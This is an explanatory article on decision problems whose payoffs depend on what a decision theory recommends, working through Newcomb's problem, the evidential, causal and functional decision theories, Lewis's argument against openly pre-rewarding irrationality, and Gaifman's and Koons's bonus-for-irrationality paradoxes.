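# Decision problems whose payoffs depend on what a decision theory recommends

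## Decision theories, Newcomb's problem and payoffs that depend on a recommendation

A decision theory is a rule that determines which options in a decision problem are permitted, given an agent's beliefs and values. Philosophers usually test such rules on invented cases, and in a few of these the payoffs depend on the rule itself. Suppose someone puts money in a closed box if and only if a certain decision theory does not permit taking the box. An agent who follows that theory cannot get the money, because the box is empty whenever the theory permits taking it. Someone who doesn't follow the theory can take the box when it is full.

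In a self-referential decision problem, a payoff depends on what a named decision theory recommends in that same problem. If such problems are legitimate tests, then perhaps no theory can do at least as well as its rivals in every problem. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argued for this conclusion from one such problem involving a box, then considered ways to resist it. Anyone who thinks these problems are not legitimate has to explain what is wrong with them. Both sides rely heavily on an older puzzle about boxes, Newcomb's problem, and on the theories that disagree about it.

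### Decision problems and what a theory permits

A decision problem consists of options, states, outcomes and credences. Options (or acts) are what the agent can do. States are ways the world might be that are outside the agent's control and affect the outcome. An option and a state together determine an outcome, and the agent assigns each outcome a utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. Credences are the agent's degrees of belief, from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* adds that no state may rule out any of the options.

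The same article illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker's credence in rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 in either weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the walker stays dry with free hands and 0 if the walker gets wet. An option's expected value is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by credence, so taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A theory that recommends maximising expected value therefore recommends taking the umbrella.

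A theory *permits* an option if choosing it complies with the theory, and *recommends* an option if it permits that one and no other. "Recommends" is often used more loosely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a theory recommends any option whose utility equals or exceeds that of every alternative, so two tied options would both qualify. The difference matters little in ordinary choices, but it can determine what is in a box whose contents depend on the theory. If the theory is indifferent between taking the box and leaving it, the box will be empty under a rule that empties it whenever the theory permits taking it, but full under a rule that empties it only when the theory recommends taking it.

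A theory might also permit no option. Skalse gives the example of ratificationism, Richard Jeffrey's proposal that an agent should choose only an option that still looks best once the agent supposes they have decided on it. In some problems, no option meets this condition.

### Newcomb's problem in EDT and CDT

The umbrella case is easy because carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather. But a student who reasons that she should take the evening off because it is more fun whether she passes her exam or fails it has made a mistake, since studying raises her chance of passing. Her credences in passing and failing have to vary with the option she is considering, and the two main decision theories differ over how.

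Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses conditional credences:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

The sum runs over the states S, u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S, and P(S | A) is the agent's credence in S conditional on doing A, which is P(S and A) divided by P(A). In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. With the utilities the book assigns, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and taking the evening off has one of −0.6.

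Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. In the version David Lewis published in 1981 the formula is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete specification of which effects each available act would have on whatever matters to the agent. Where the act has no influence on the states, the hypotheses amount to the states themselves, and the agent uses plain unconditional credences. CDT agrees with EDT about the student, because studying really does cause passing. They part ways when an act is a sign of something that it does not cause.

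EDT and CDT disagree about a story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. In the textbook's version, smoking adds one unit of utility whether or not the smoker gets cancer, cancer subtracts ten, and the agent's credence in getting cancer is 0.8 conditional on smoking and 0.2 conditional on abstaining. Under EDT, smoking has an expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so EDT recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking, because abstaining doesn't change whether the agent has the gene.

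Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with a predictor in place of the gene. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The predictor, a being or program, forecasts the agent's choice and fills two boxes accordingly before the agent chooses. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the usual figures. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. The predictor has been right 99% of the time and has already left. The agent knows all this and may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

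| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. For EDT, one-boxing makes it 99% likely that the opaque box is full, and two-boxing makes it 99% likely that it is empty:

V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, by a wide margin.

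Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box, so CDT treats the contents as fixed. Let p be the agent's credence that the box is full.

U(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better in each column of the table, and therefore for every value of p. So CDT recommends two-boxing, and the agent doesn't need to know p.

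The disagreement does not require a near-perfect predictor. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that if the predictor has accuracy R, EDT favours one-boxing whenever R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, or when R is above 0.5005. But the predictor must have accuracy R among one-boxers and also among two-boxers. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes and the predictor always forecasts two-boxing, its overall accuracy is 99%, but every one-boxer finds an empty box. EDT would then compare $0 with $1,000 and recommend two-boxing.

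EDT's recommendation also depends on what the agent knows about itself. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. EDT then gives her no more reason to one-box than CDT does. A more technical version of this problem arises because EDT's formula divides by P(A), so it is undefined if the agent gives A a credence of zero. An agent already certain of two-boxing therefore cannot evaluate one-boxing and, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, will two-box.

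By Neal's count, the argument has gone on for 57 years without a consensus. One-boxers argue that people who one-box mostly leave with a million dollars, while people who two-box mostly leave with a thousand. Two-boxers argue that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both whether it was empty or full, so there seems to be no need to wait for the advice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the two-boxers' explanation of why one-boxers end up richer by comparing the problem to air travel. People who fly business class tend to be richer than people who fly economy, but it doesn't follow that flying business class would make anyone rich. On this view, the one-boxers had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, picked the worse option, and did well only because somebody had offered them such good options. Causal decision theorists often express this by saying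 that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which grew out of Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory (TDT), evaluates the output of the agent's decision procedure instead of the physical act. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives FDT's formula as Σ P(S | do(FDT(P, G) = A)) × u(A, S), where P is the agent's credence function and G is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" means that the agent supposes its own procedure yields A and changes everything that depends on that output, including any accurate prediction of it. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is then 99% likely to be full if the procedure yields one-boxing and 1% likely if it yields two-boxing. FDT therefore compares the same $990,000 and $11,000 as EDT, and one-boxes. Unlike EDT, it recommends smoking in the gene story, because the gene is not a prediction of anyone's reasoning. And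 if 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, and the predictor looks only at the agent's eye colour, a blue-eyed follower of FDT takes both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on how she reasons. FDT's main gap, as its proponents admit, is that nobody has a full account of what would be the case if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one.

### What a payoff can depend on

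A problem's payoffs can depend on the agent's act, a prediction of that act, the theory the agent uses, or the output of a named theory that the agent may never have heard of. Whether the problem "rewards irrationality" or punishes a theory depends on which of these determines the payoffs.

| The payoff depends on | A box of this kind |
|---|---|
| The act | The box holds $1,000, and anyone who takes it gets the money. |
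| A prediction of this agent's act | The box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor forecast that this agent would take it alone. |
| The theory this agent uses | The box holds $1,000,000 if a mind reader finds that this agent follows EDT. |
| The output of a named theory | The box holds $2,000 unless CDT permits taking it, whoever is choosing. |

One way to distinguish these is to change who is choosing and see whether the box's contents change. If someone with no decision theory one-boxes out of superstition, Newcomb's predictor will fill the box just as it would for a follower of EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the problem on the grounds that how or why someone one-boxes makes no difference to the predictor, so long as they do it predictably.

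The superstitious one-boxer, however, gets nothing from the mind reader's box, because the money goes to followers of EDT whatever they do. A problem is discriminating if the payoff depends directly on which decision theory the agent uses. It is easy to build one that favours any given theory, even a silly one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in most situations, but very well if a reliable predictor pays exactly the people who follow it.

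A box whose contents depend on CDT's output holds the same amount for every chooser. Skalse observes that a person can set up such a box without knowing which theory the chooser follows. They only need to be able to compute what CDT permits, which a follower of CDT should be able to do anyway. Two-boxers complain that one-boxers had better options in Newcomb's problem, but that complaint does not obviously apply here, because everyone has the same options.

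This separation is less clear when the chooser follows the named theory. If she follows CDT, a calculation of what CDT permits is close to a forecast of her own act, whereas for anyone else it is only an earlier calculation. This is a large part of why people disagree over whether these problems are fair, meaning that payoffs depend on what the agent chooses or would choose and not on how the agent reaches the choice.

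### Three senses of "well-posed"

Someone who says a problem isn't well-posed may mean that its description is inconsistent, that the description doesn't specify each option's payoff, or that the problem isn't a fair basis for comparing decision theories. These are separate objections, so a problem can be open to one but not another.

Variants of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes supply examples of the first two. Suppose the predictor never errs, and a contrary person takes both boxes if she sees the million in the second, but takes only the second box if it is empty. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, the million is there and she takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, the second box is empty and she takes only that box. Either forecast is wrong, as Neal notes, so a description that includes both this person and an unerring predictor is inconsistent. Allowing the predictor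 to make mistakes removes the inconsistency.

If the agent is instead an obliging person, who takes only the second box when it contains the million and both boxes when it doesn't, whatever the predictor forecasts will come true. This description is consistent, but it leaves open whether the second box is full, and so whether taking it alone pays $1,000,000 or nothing. Failing to specify what an option pays is different from the agent not knowing what it pays. In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent doesn't know what is in the opaque box, but the predictor's forecast has settled it.

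The decision problem that gives the alphabetical rule a large payoff is consistent and specifies exactly what everyone gets, but it is still a poor way to compare theories. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that CDT does worse than FDT in a problem that punishes people for using CDT, but they think this is very little evidence about which theory is better for making decisions.

When a box's contents depend on what a theory recommends in the same problem, the problem's description has to be checked for consistency. What CDT permits depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that the box is full, and whether the box is full depends on what CDT permits. Suppose the agent can work out both, and gets $1,000 for leaving the box alone. The description then needs a fixed point, which is a recommendation that remains correct once its own effects on the problem are counted. If the box holds $2,000 when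 CDT recommends taking it and nothing otherwise, there are two fixed points. An agent certain that CDT recommends taking the box expects $2,000 and should take it, while an agent certain that CDT recommends leaving it expects nothing inside and should leave it. The description doesn't determine which of the two CDT recommends. If the box instead holds the money only when CDT recommends leaving it, an agent certain of either recommendation should do the opposite.

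## Lewis's argument that some rewards for irrational choice are impossible, 1978–1981

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of CDT, concluded from Newcomb's problem that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), which grew out of a talk he gave in November 1978, Lewis asked whether one-boxers must also accept this conclusion.

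The title comes from the one-boxers' taunt: if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? Lewis, a two-boxer, gave the usual reply that two-boxers never had a million to take because the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since "rewards" suggests that the irrational choice causes the payment, which two-boxers deny.

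Whether a choice counts as irrational depends on the decision theory used to judge it. Lewis called an option V-rational if it maximises V, the expected value that EDT uses, and U-rational if it maximises U, the expected value that CDT uses. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem is V-rational but U-irrational. Gibbard and Harper had U-irrationality in mind.

Lewis tried to construct a problem in which a predictor openly pre-rewards V-irrationality, to find out whether a predictor could pre-reward irrationality whichever standard was correct. If so, one-boxers and two-boxers could both accept the moral, and the taunt would lose its force even for people who accept EDT. If not, the moral would be two-boxer doctrine that one-boxers could consistently deny.

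### The predictor changes sides

The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor announces a different policy. It will leave the million if and only if it forecasts that the agent will make the V-irrational choice, whichever that is. If neither choice is V-irrational, it will never leave the million. The agent believes the announcement and is convinced or nearly convinced that the forecast is correct.

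This decision problem is self-referential but not discriminating, because the predictor forecasts what the agent will do, and which theory she follows makes no difference.

Lewis argued that no such problem is possible. Let M be the proposition that the million is in the opaque box, and let utility equal dollars. Then:

V(one-boxing) = P(M | one-boxing) × $1,000,000

V(two-boxing) = P(M | two-boxing) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

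Dividing both lines by $1,000,000 turns the sure $1,000 into 0.001. One-boxing is therefore V-irrational exactly when

P(M | one-boxing) < P(M | two-boxing) + 0.001

If the left side is larger, two-boxing is V-irrational, and if the two sides are equal, EDT permits both choices. These are the only possibilities, so Lewis considered each in turn. In the figures below, the agent thinks the predictor is 99% reliable whichever choice she makes.

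Suppose one-boxing is V-irrational. The policy then puts the million in the box when the predictor forecasts one-boxing, so P(M | one-boxing) is 0.99 and P(M | two-boxing) is 0.01. One-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing, which contradicts the supposition.

Suppose instead that two-boxing is V-irrational. The million then goes to people the predictor expects to take both boxes. One-boxing has an expected value of $10,000 and two-boxing $991,000, so EDT recommends two-boxing, and this supposition is also false.

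The remaining possibility is that the choices are tied. Then neither is V-irrational, so there is no million. But without the million, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000, so the choices are not tied.

The predictor has promised to pay for whichever choice is not V-rational, but promising to pay for a choice makes that choice V-rational. Lewis remarked that the predictor cannot pay on those terms, whatever else it may be able to do. The description is therefore inconsistent, and the problem is not well-posed in the most basic sense. In the terms introduced earlier, it has no fixed point.

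The argument assumes that the agent knows one-boxing is V-irrational. Otherwise, the fact that it is V-irrational would not lead her to a high credence that one-boxers get the million. To know this fact, she needs some knowledge of her own credences and utilities, and she has to make a simple comparison. An agent who could not do so might fully believe the announcement without knowing which choice it favoured.

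### How good the predictor has to be

Lewis wrote "≈ 1" and "≈ 0" for the conditional credences and did not say how close the approximation has to be, though this hardly matters for two of the three cases. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) had already defined a suitable measure, the "average estimated reliability" of a predictor. It is the average of the agent's credence *a* that the forecast is right given that she one-boxes and her credence *b* that it is right given that she two-boxes.

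If one-boxing is V-irrational, the million is there when the predictor forecasts one-boxing, so P(M | one-boxing) = a and P(M | two-boxing) = 1 − b. One-boxing then remains V-irrational only if a < 1 − b + 0.001, that is, if the average of a and b is below 0.5005. An average of 0.5005 or above gives a contradiction. EDT and CDT begin to disagree at the same figure in the ordinary Newcomb problem, for the same reason.

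If two-boxing is V-irrational, the conditional credences are 1 − a and b, and two-boxing remains V-irrational only if 1 − a > b + 0.001, which requires the average of a and b to be below 0.4995. Even a predictor that tosses a coin produces a contradiction, because its forecast is useless and the extra $1,000 therefore makes two-boxing the better choice.

In the tied case, the predictor's policy is to leave no million whatever it forecasts, so a mistaken forecast cannot put one in the box. A million could be there only if the predictor departed from its policy or misjudged the tie. If the agent is certain that neither has happened, both conditional credences are exactly 0, and a tie is impossible. But suppose she has a slight doubt, so that P(M | one-boxing) is 0.001 and P(M | two-boxing) is 0. Both credences are close to 0, yet one-boxing is then worth $1,000 on average and two-boxing is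 worth $1,000 for certain, so the two options tie.

| Supposition | When the policy leaves a million | What yields a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing is V-irrational | On a forecast of one-boxing | Average reliability of 0.5005 or more |
| Two-boxing is V-irrational | On a forecast of two-boxing | Average reliability of 0.4995 or more |
| Neither is V-irrational | Never | A credence in the million, given one-boxing, below 0.001 |

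So Lewis's "≈ 0" in the tied case has to mean "less than one in a thousand", a much stricter requirement than in the other two cases. (A larger doubt would be harmless if it were the same for both choices, since a tie needs a difference of exactly 0.001.) This gap does little damage to his larger purpose, though. In the consistent story that his argument fails to rule out, EDT permits both choices, so nobody chooses V-irrationally and the predictor doesn't pre-reward any V-irrational choice.

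### Why the same announcement works against CDT

Suppose the predictor announces that it will leave the million if and only if it forecasts the *U*-irrational choice. According to CDT, two-boxing is $1,000 better however likely the million is, so one-boxing is *U*-irrational both before and after the announcement. The new policy therefore amounts to leaving the million if and only if the predictor forecasts one-boxing, which is Newcomb's problem.

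The announcement leads the agent to believe that if she one-boxes, she has probably got a million. EDT uses that conditional credence to evaluate one-boxing, so anyone who changes it can change what is V-rational. CDT ignores it because one-boxing would not cause the million to be there. The lack of causal influence matters here, not the order of events. Lewis pointed out in the 1979 paper that the predictor could even make its forecast after the choice, provided the choice had no effect on the forecast.

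CDT has this stability in Newcomb's problem because the agent receives whatever is in the opaque box under either choice. The closed box described earlier holds $2,000 only when CDT recommends leaving it. In that case, her opinion about the contents affects U as well, and CDT has the same trouble that EDT has in Lewis's new problem. So the argument shows only that CDT avoids this trouble in Newcomb's problem, not that it does so with every self-referential box.

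### Rewards that come as a surprise

Lewis did not conclude that V-irrational people can never get rich. A predictor can pre-reward V-irrationality if it does so by surprise.

For instance, the predictor might advertise the usual Newcomb policy while secretly leaving the million for people it expects to take both boxes. An agent who believes the advertisement has a credence of only 0.01 that she will find the million, given that she two-boxes. Two-boxing is therefore V-irrational for her, with an expected value of $11,000 against $990,000 for one-boxing. If she two-boxes anyway, she will probably find $1,001,000. This is not a contradiction, because her false belief about the policy determines what is V-rational for her, while the true policy determines what she gets.

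Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem have no such excuse for being poor; as Lewis put it, they "did not plead surprise". They know beforehand that people who take both boxes nearly always leave with a thousand dollars, and they do the same. An evidential decision theorist could never be in the corresponding position, because if an agent expects that only one of her choices will bring a reward, and the reward is large enough to outweigh everything else, that expectation makes the choice V-rational.

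This last point follows directly from the formula for V. It is simpler than the three-case argument and does not depend on it. It requires no box whose contents refer to EDT and no assumption about whether the agent can work out what EDT permits.

### An agent who is sure of choosing rationally

Lewis reported an objection, raised in discussion, that the new problem may be possible after all, with two-boxing as the V-rational choice. The agent might reason that she is going to do the V-rational thing, so the predictor has almost certainly foreseen this and left no million. The V-rational thing is then to take both boxes and collect the $1,000. (Haim Gaifman later proposed a ban on reasons for a choice that refer to one's own choosing, as her reasoning does.) If the objection were right, one-boxers would have to concede that a predictor can openly pre-reward V-irrationality.

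The objector says the three-case argument does not apply to this agent, because she is certain that she won't one-box. Her credence in one-boxing is 0, so P(M | one-boxing) is undefined.

Lewis answered that someone who is still deliberating is not yet sure, even implicitly, what she will do. If she is sure, her decision problem has collapsed, and the difference between V-rational and V-irrational actions is no longer defined. He credited the point about the collapse to Richard Jeffrey. If she isn't sure, she must be unsure of her credences, her utilities, or the standard of rationality she will conform to. Lewis thought that in this case she was most plausibly unsure of the standard. Either way, he said, we may not suppose that she is both deliberating and certain that she will do the V-rational thing.

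The part of this answer about the formula seems right. The objector needs one-boxing to be V-irrational, which means it has a lower V than two-boxing. Setting the credence in one-boxing to 0 avoids Lewis's contradiction, but it also leaves the V of one-boxing undefined, and an undefined quantity isn't lower than anything.

One might repair the objection by letting the agent have a credence conditional on an act she is certain not to perform. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) mentions that a theory of credence could allow this. We would then have to say what she believes about the box, supposing she one-boxes. If she supposes that the predictor foresaw this, P(M | one-boxing) is close to 1 and the contradiction returns. If she supposes instead that the predictor wrongly forecast two-boxing, P(M | one-boxing) is close to 0, two-boxing is V-rational,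 and the story is consistent. But then a is about 0 and b is about 1, which gives an average reliability of 0.5. She no longer believes that the predictor can recognise a one-boxer, and would be very surprised to find a million if she did one-box.

Lewis's claim about deliberation is more doubtful. Philosophers call this claim, or one close to it, the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that people do not assign credences of 0 or 1 to the options they are choosing among, from a strong thesis, that they assign those options no credences at all. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends something like the strong thesis. Lewis needs only the weak one, so he could accept much of Alan Hájek's argument in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) that people may rationally have credences about their own options while they deliberate.

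Even the weak thesis faces counterexamples. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, imagines someone who becomes certain that she will adopt a child because her best friend, whom she trusts, is confident that she will. But she doesn't yet see her reasons as the friend expects, and she still has a momentous decision to make. As she gradually comes to see them that way, her confidence in the prediction can only grow. For Hieronymi, whether one will do something and whether to do it are different questions, and different considerations bear on them. Deliberation becomes unreasonable when the outcome doesn't depend on the decision, but an outcome can be certain and still depend on it.

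Her example does not apply straightforwardly to Lewis's objector. The agent in the new problem is certain because of her own reasoning about which choice is V-rational, and Hieronymi grants that someone who predicts her choice from her own reasons may thereby make the decision. But the story is easily changed so that the agent learns from a trusted friend that she will take both boxes. She could then be certain and still deliberate, and Lewis would have to fall back on the formula, in which V(one-boxing) is still undefined.

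Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, are more sympathetic to Lewis. They compare deliberating to updating one's beliefs. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, learned something new at lunch, and is now thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her credence as 75%, although a record of it may survive in her mind. Similarly, an agent may have been certain yesterday that she would two-box, but she is reviewing that certainty while she deliberates. Liu and Price think that much of the dispute is about which mental states deserve the name "credence". If so, whether Hieronymi's chooser is a counterexample to Lewis depends partly on whether the belief she took from her friend still counts as a credence while she deliberates.

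Lewis also dismissed one kind of agent too quickly. As Rabinowicz notes, being certain of one's own rationality leads to certainty about one's choice only if one can work out which choice is rational. Suppose an agent is certain that she will do the V-rational thing but has not worked out what it is, and gives each choice a credence of 0.5. She is still deliberating. Conditional on making either choice, she believes that the choice was V-rational and so that there is no million. Both conditional credences in the million are therefore close to 0, and V favours two-boxing by about $1,000. This makes one-boxing V-irrational, so under the announced policy the million is there if the predictor forecasts one-boxing.

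This is almost the objector's story, and it is consistent and involves no division by zero. It lasts only until the agent notices what her credences imply. She then becomes certain that she will two-box, which returns her to the position Lewis called a collapse. So an agent may face the new problem, but only if she can't tell which choice is V-irrational. Even then, she would not expect a million from one-boxing, so getting it would surprise her, as Lewis's qualification requires.

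### The standoff

Lewis wrote that he regretted the result. He had hoped to show one-boxers that, by their own standard as well as by his, a predictor could ensure that "the smart ain't rich", but at least the obvious way of showing this had failed. Two-boxers can still consistently think that the one-boxers' millions prove nothing, while one-boxers can think that they prove a good deal, because on the one-boxers' conception of rationality nobody can be sure, when choosing, that the irrational choice will bring riches and the rational one won't.

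Elsewhere Lewis wrote that EDT gives the wrong answer in Newcomb problems and commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". He saw a standoff only over the argument from riches, which Ian Wells and Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, have since taken up again. As Lewis left it in 1981, each side could explain the one-boxers' wealth in its own terms, and neither explanation gave the other side a reason to change its mind.

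## Bonuses for irrational choice and Gaifman's ban on circular reasons, 1983–1999

In Lewis's problem, a predictor pays in advance for a choice that EDT rejects. The philosopher Haim Gaifman devised a puzzle with no predictor and no named theory, in which someone offers a bonus for acting irrationally and pays it afterwards. He published a version in 1983, based on an idea of G. Schwartz. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999), he used the puzzle to support a general rule about what can count as a reason for a choice.

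### The Irrational Man

Mr Z. shows Adam two boxes, each containing $10. Adam may take the left-hand box or both boxes. Before Adam decides, Z. tells him that he will get a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Adam believes that Z. is serious, completely trustworthy and a perfect reasoner.

Without the bonus, Adam should take both boxes. Taking one is therefore the obvious way to be irrational, and with the bonus it would bring him $110. But taking one box because he expects $110 is rational, so Z. won't pay. Adam could instead take both boxes as the irrational choice, expecting $120, but that expectation makes this choice rational too. Any choice he makes to get the bonus disqualifies him from it, and whatever he does, he will immediately wish he had done the other thing.

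Gaifman defines two kinds of rational choice by what the agent believes about the alternatives. A choice *x* is strongly rational if, for every alternative *y*, the agent believes that *y* is not better than *x*. It is weakly rational if there is no alternative that the agent believes is better. A choice is irrational if it isn't even weakly rational, and non-rational if it isn't strongly rational.

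| What Adam believes about the option he rejects | Strongly rational? | Weakly rational? |
|---|---|---|
| It is not better | Yes | Yes |
| He has no belief either way | No | Yes |
| It is better | No | No |

The three rows correspond to classifying a sentence as true, neither true nor false, or false. Gaifman used this correspondence to compare Adam's problem with the Liar paradox, which comes from the sentence "This sentence is false". If the sentence is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true. Z.'s offer leads to a paradox whether "irrationally" has its strict sense or also covers non-rational choices. In the strict sense the offer behaves like "This sentence is false", and in the broader sense it behaves like "This sentence is not true".

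Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the Liar paradox can return after the natural response of classifying the sentence as neither true nor false. He called this the Strengthened Liar. If "This sentence is not true" is neither true nor false, then it isn't true, which is what it states. Adam can reason the same way. He concludes that no choice of his can earn the bonus, so he ignores it and decides to take both boxes for $20. But once he does, taking both is the only rational choice, so taking one would be irrational and would earn the bonus after all.

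Gaifman answers both paradoxes the same way. The Liar sentence has no truth-conditions, so there is nothing to compare with the facts, and calling it "neither" doesn't make it true. Z.'s promise describes no condition that a rational agent can use in deliberation. Adam believes that taking one box is worse than taking both, but he cannot infer that taking one would earn the bonus, so he should take the $20.

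Gaifman thinks no less drastic solution will work. Someone suggested to him that Adam, unable to say which option is better, should rationally toss a coin and accept losing the bonus. Gaifman replied that tossing the coin is then a third option, which brings no bonus if Adam chooses it rationally. It is then worth $15 on average, so he should prefer the $20 from taking both boxes. That makes taking both the only rational choice again, and the paradox returns.

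### The Rational Man

Suppose Z. instead offers the $100 for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expecting the bonus, and gets it, for a total of $120. Gaifman compares this offer with the Truth Teller, "This sentence is true", which produces no contradiction but, like the Liar, has no truth-conditions.

The puzzle is that the bonus gives Adam no extra reason to take both boxes. Suppose the second box is hard to open. According to Gaifman, Adam should spend no more than $10 on opening it, because that is all it holds. If he pays someone $11 to open it, he acts non-rationally and forfeits the bonus.

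But this verdict doesn't follow from the definition of strong rationality. If Adam expects $109 from hiring the locksmith and taking both boxes, and only $10 from taking one, he believes that the alternative is not better. His choice is therefore strongly rational under the definition, and Z. should pay. Even without the locksmith, Adam could believe that taking one box is rational and will bring $110, while taking both would be irrational and bring $20. If he then takes one box, his choice is strongly rational, Z. pays him, and his belief is correct.

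So the Rational Man has two fixed points, as does the problem with the box that holds $2,000 when CDT recommends taking it. Gaifman accepts only the one in which Adam takes both boxes. To exclude the other, he needs a rule that bars Adam from using the bonus as a reason.

### Koons's empty box and Sorensen's demon

Koons (1992) adapted Gaifman's example in the introduction to *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality*. Rowena lets Columna take box A, which is empty, or box B, which holds $100, but not both. She promises a bonus of $1,000 if Columna makes an irrational choice. Rowena and Columna are ideal reasoners, Rowena always keeps her promises, and each knows all this, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

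If taking A is irrational, it pays $1,000, which is $900 more than B, so taking A is rational. If taking A is not irrational, it pays at least $100 less than B, so taking A is irrational. Taking A is therefore irrational if and only if it is not irrational.

Koons applies "irrational" to an option and compares payoffs, whereas Gaifman applies it to a choice together with the beliefs behind it. Adam might take one box on a whim and get $110. Columna can't act on a whim, because everyone knows she is an ideal reasoner. So Koons's version leads directly to a contradiction, which he took to show that something is wrong with ordinary principles of rationality. He had already argued in his dissertation, *Analogues of the Liar Paradox in Systems of Epistemic Logic* (1987), that principles game theorists presuppose are inconsistent as naively formulated. Koons's book proposes that context determines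 how to interpret such paradoxical statements. On such a view, "irrational" may mean something slightly different in Rowena's promise than in a later verdict on Columna's reasoning.

In a puzzle from Roy Sorensen's *Blindspots* (1988), reprinted in Futility Closet's *Rational Self-Denial*, a reliable demon predicts which of two boxes someone will take and puts $1,000 in the other. The two boxes are equally good until Sorensen, following Brian Skyrms, adds a small bonus for taking box B. The payment rule doesn't mention rationality, but the bonus seems to make B the uniquely rational choice. Anyone who knows this can infer that the money is in A, and so has a reason to take A. Sorensen then raises the bonus to $900 and asks whether it wouldn't be irrational to give up a sure $900.

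For CDT, that depends on how accurate the demon is. Take an agent who is certain that she will choose B. If the demon is right 99% of the time, A is worth $990 to her and B is worth $10 plus the $900 bonus, so even the large bonus doesn't keep her from switching. If the demon is right only 90% of the time, A is worth $900 and B $1,000, so she has no reason to switch. The two are equal at 95%. Under EDT, she has no reason to switch in either case. With the 99% demon, A is worth $10 and B $910, and any bonus would make B the better choice.

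So Sorensen's puzzle, unlike the other two, depends on which decision theory is correct. It also shows that an agent may be unable to settle on a choice even if the offer doesn't mention rationality. This can happen when she can predict her own choice from what is rational and her payoff depends on such a prediction.

### Is the game simply inconsistent?

Some people told Gaifman that there is no paradox in the Irrational Man, because nobody could set up such a game. The bonus rule seems to imply that Adam maximises his utility if and only if he acts so as not to maximise it, since he would maximise it by getting the $100. That would be like a rule under which a player wins if and only if he tries not to win.

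Gaifman replied that the rule has this implication only if Adam, as a rational agent, can get the $100. He can't, so the most he can make is $20, by taking both boxes. The promise is "not contradictory but inert".

An onlooker who knew what Adam was thinking could also check whether Z. owed him the bonus. If Adam took both boxes because $20 is more than $10, Z. owes him nothing. If he took one box on a whim, believing that he would have done better to take both, he has earned the $100 bonus, which he probably did not expect. Gaifman compares the case with Moore's paradox, in which Moore cannot coherently assert that there is a finch in the garden but he doesn't believe it, although anyone else can coherently assert this about him.

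A table of Z.'s payments supports the claim that his rule is consistent:

| | Adam believes taking one is better | Adam believes taking both is better |
|---|---|---|
| He takes one box | $10 | $110 |
| He takes both boxes | $120 | $20 |

Every cell contains a definite amount, so the offer is well-posed in the first two senses. It isn't a fair problem, because two people who take the same boxes for different reasons may get different amounts.

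In each column of the table, the option that Adam believes to be worse pays more. Suppose he believes that taking both boxes is better. He knows Z.'s rule and presumably knows what he believes, so he can infer that taking one box would pay $110. He would then no longer believe that taking both is better. Gaifman's solution is therefore stable only if Adam may not use this inference, which any onlooker can make, and that restriction needs a justification beyond the fact that it blocks the paradox.

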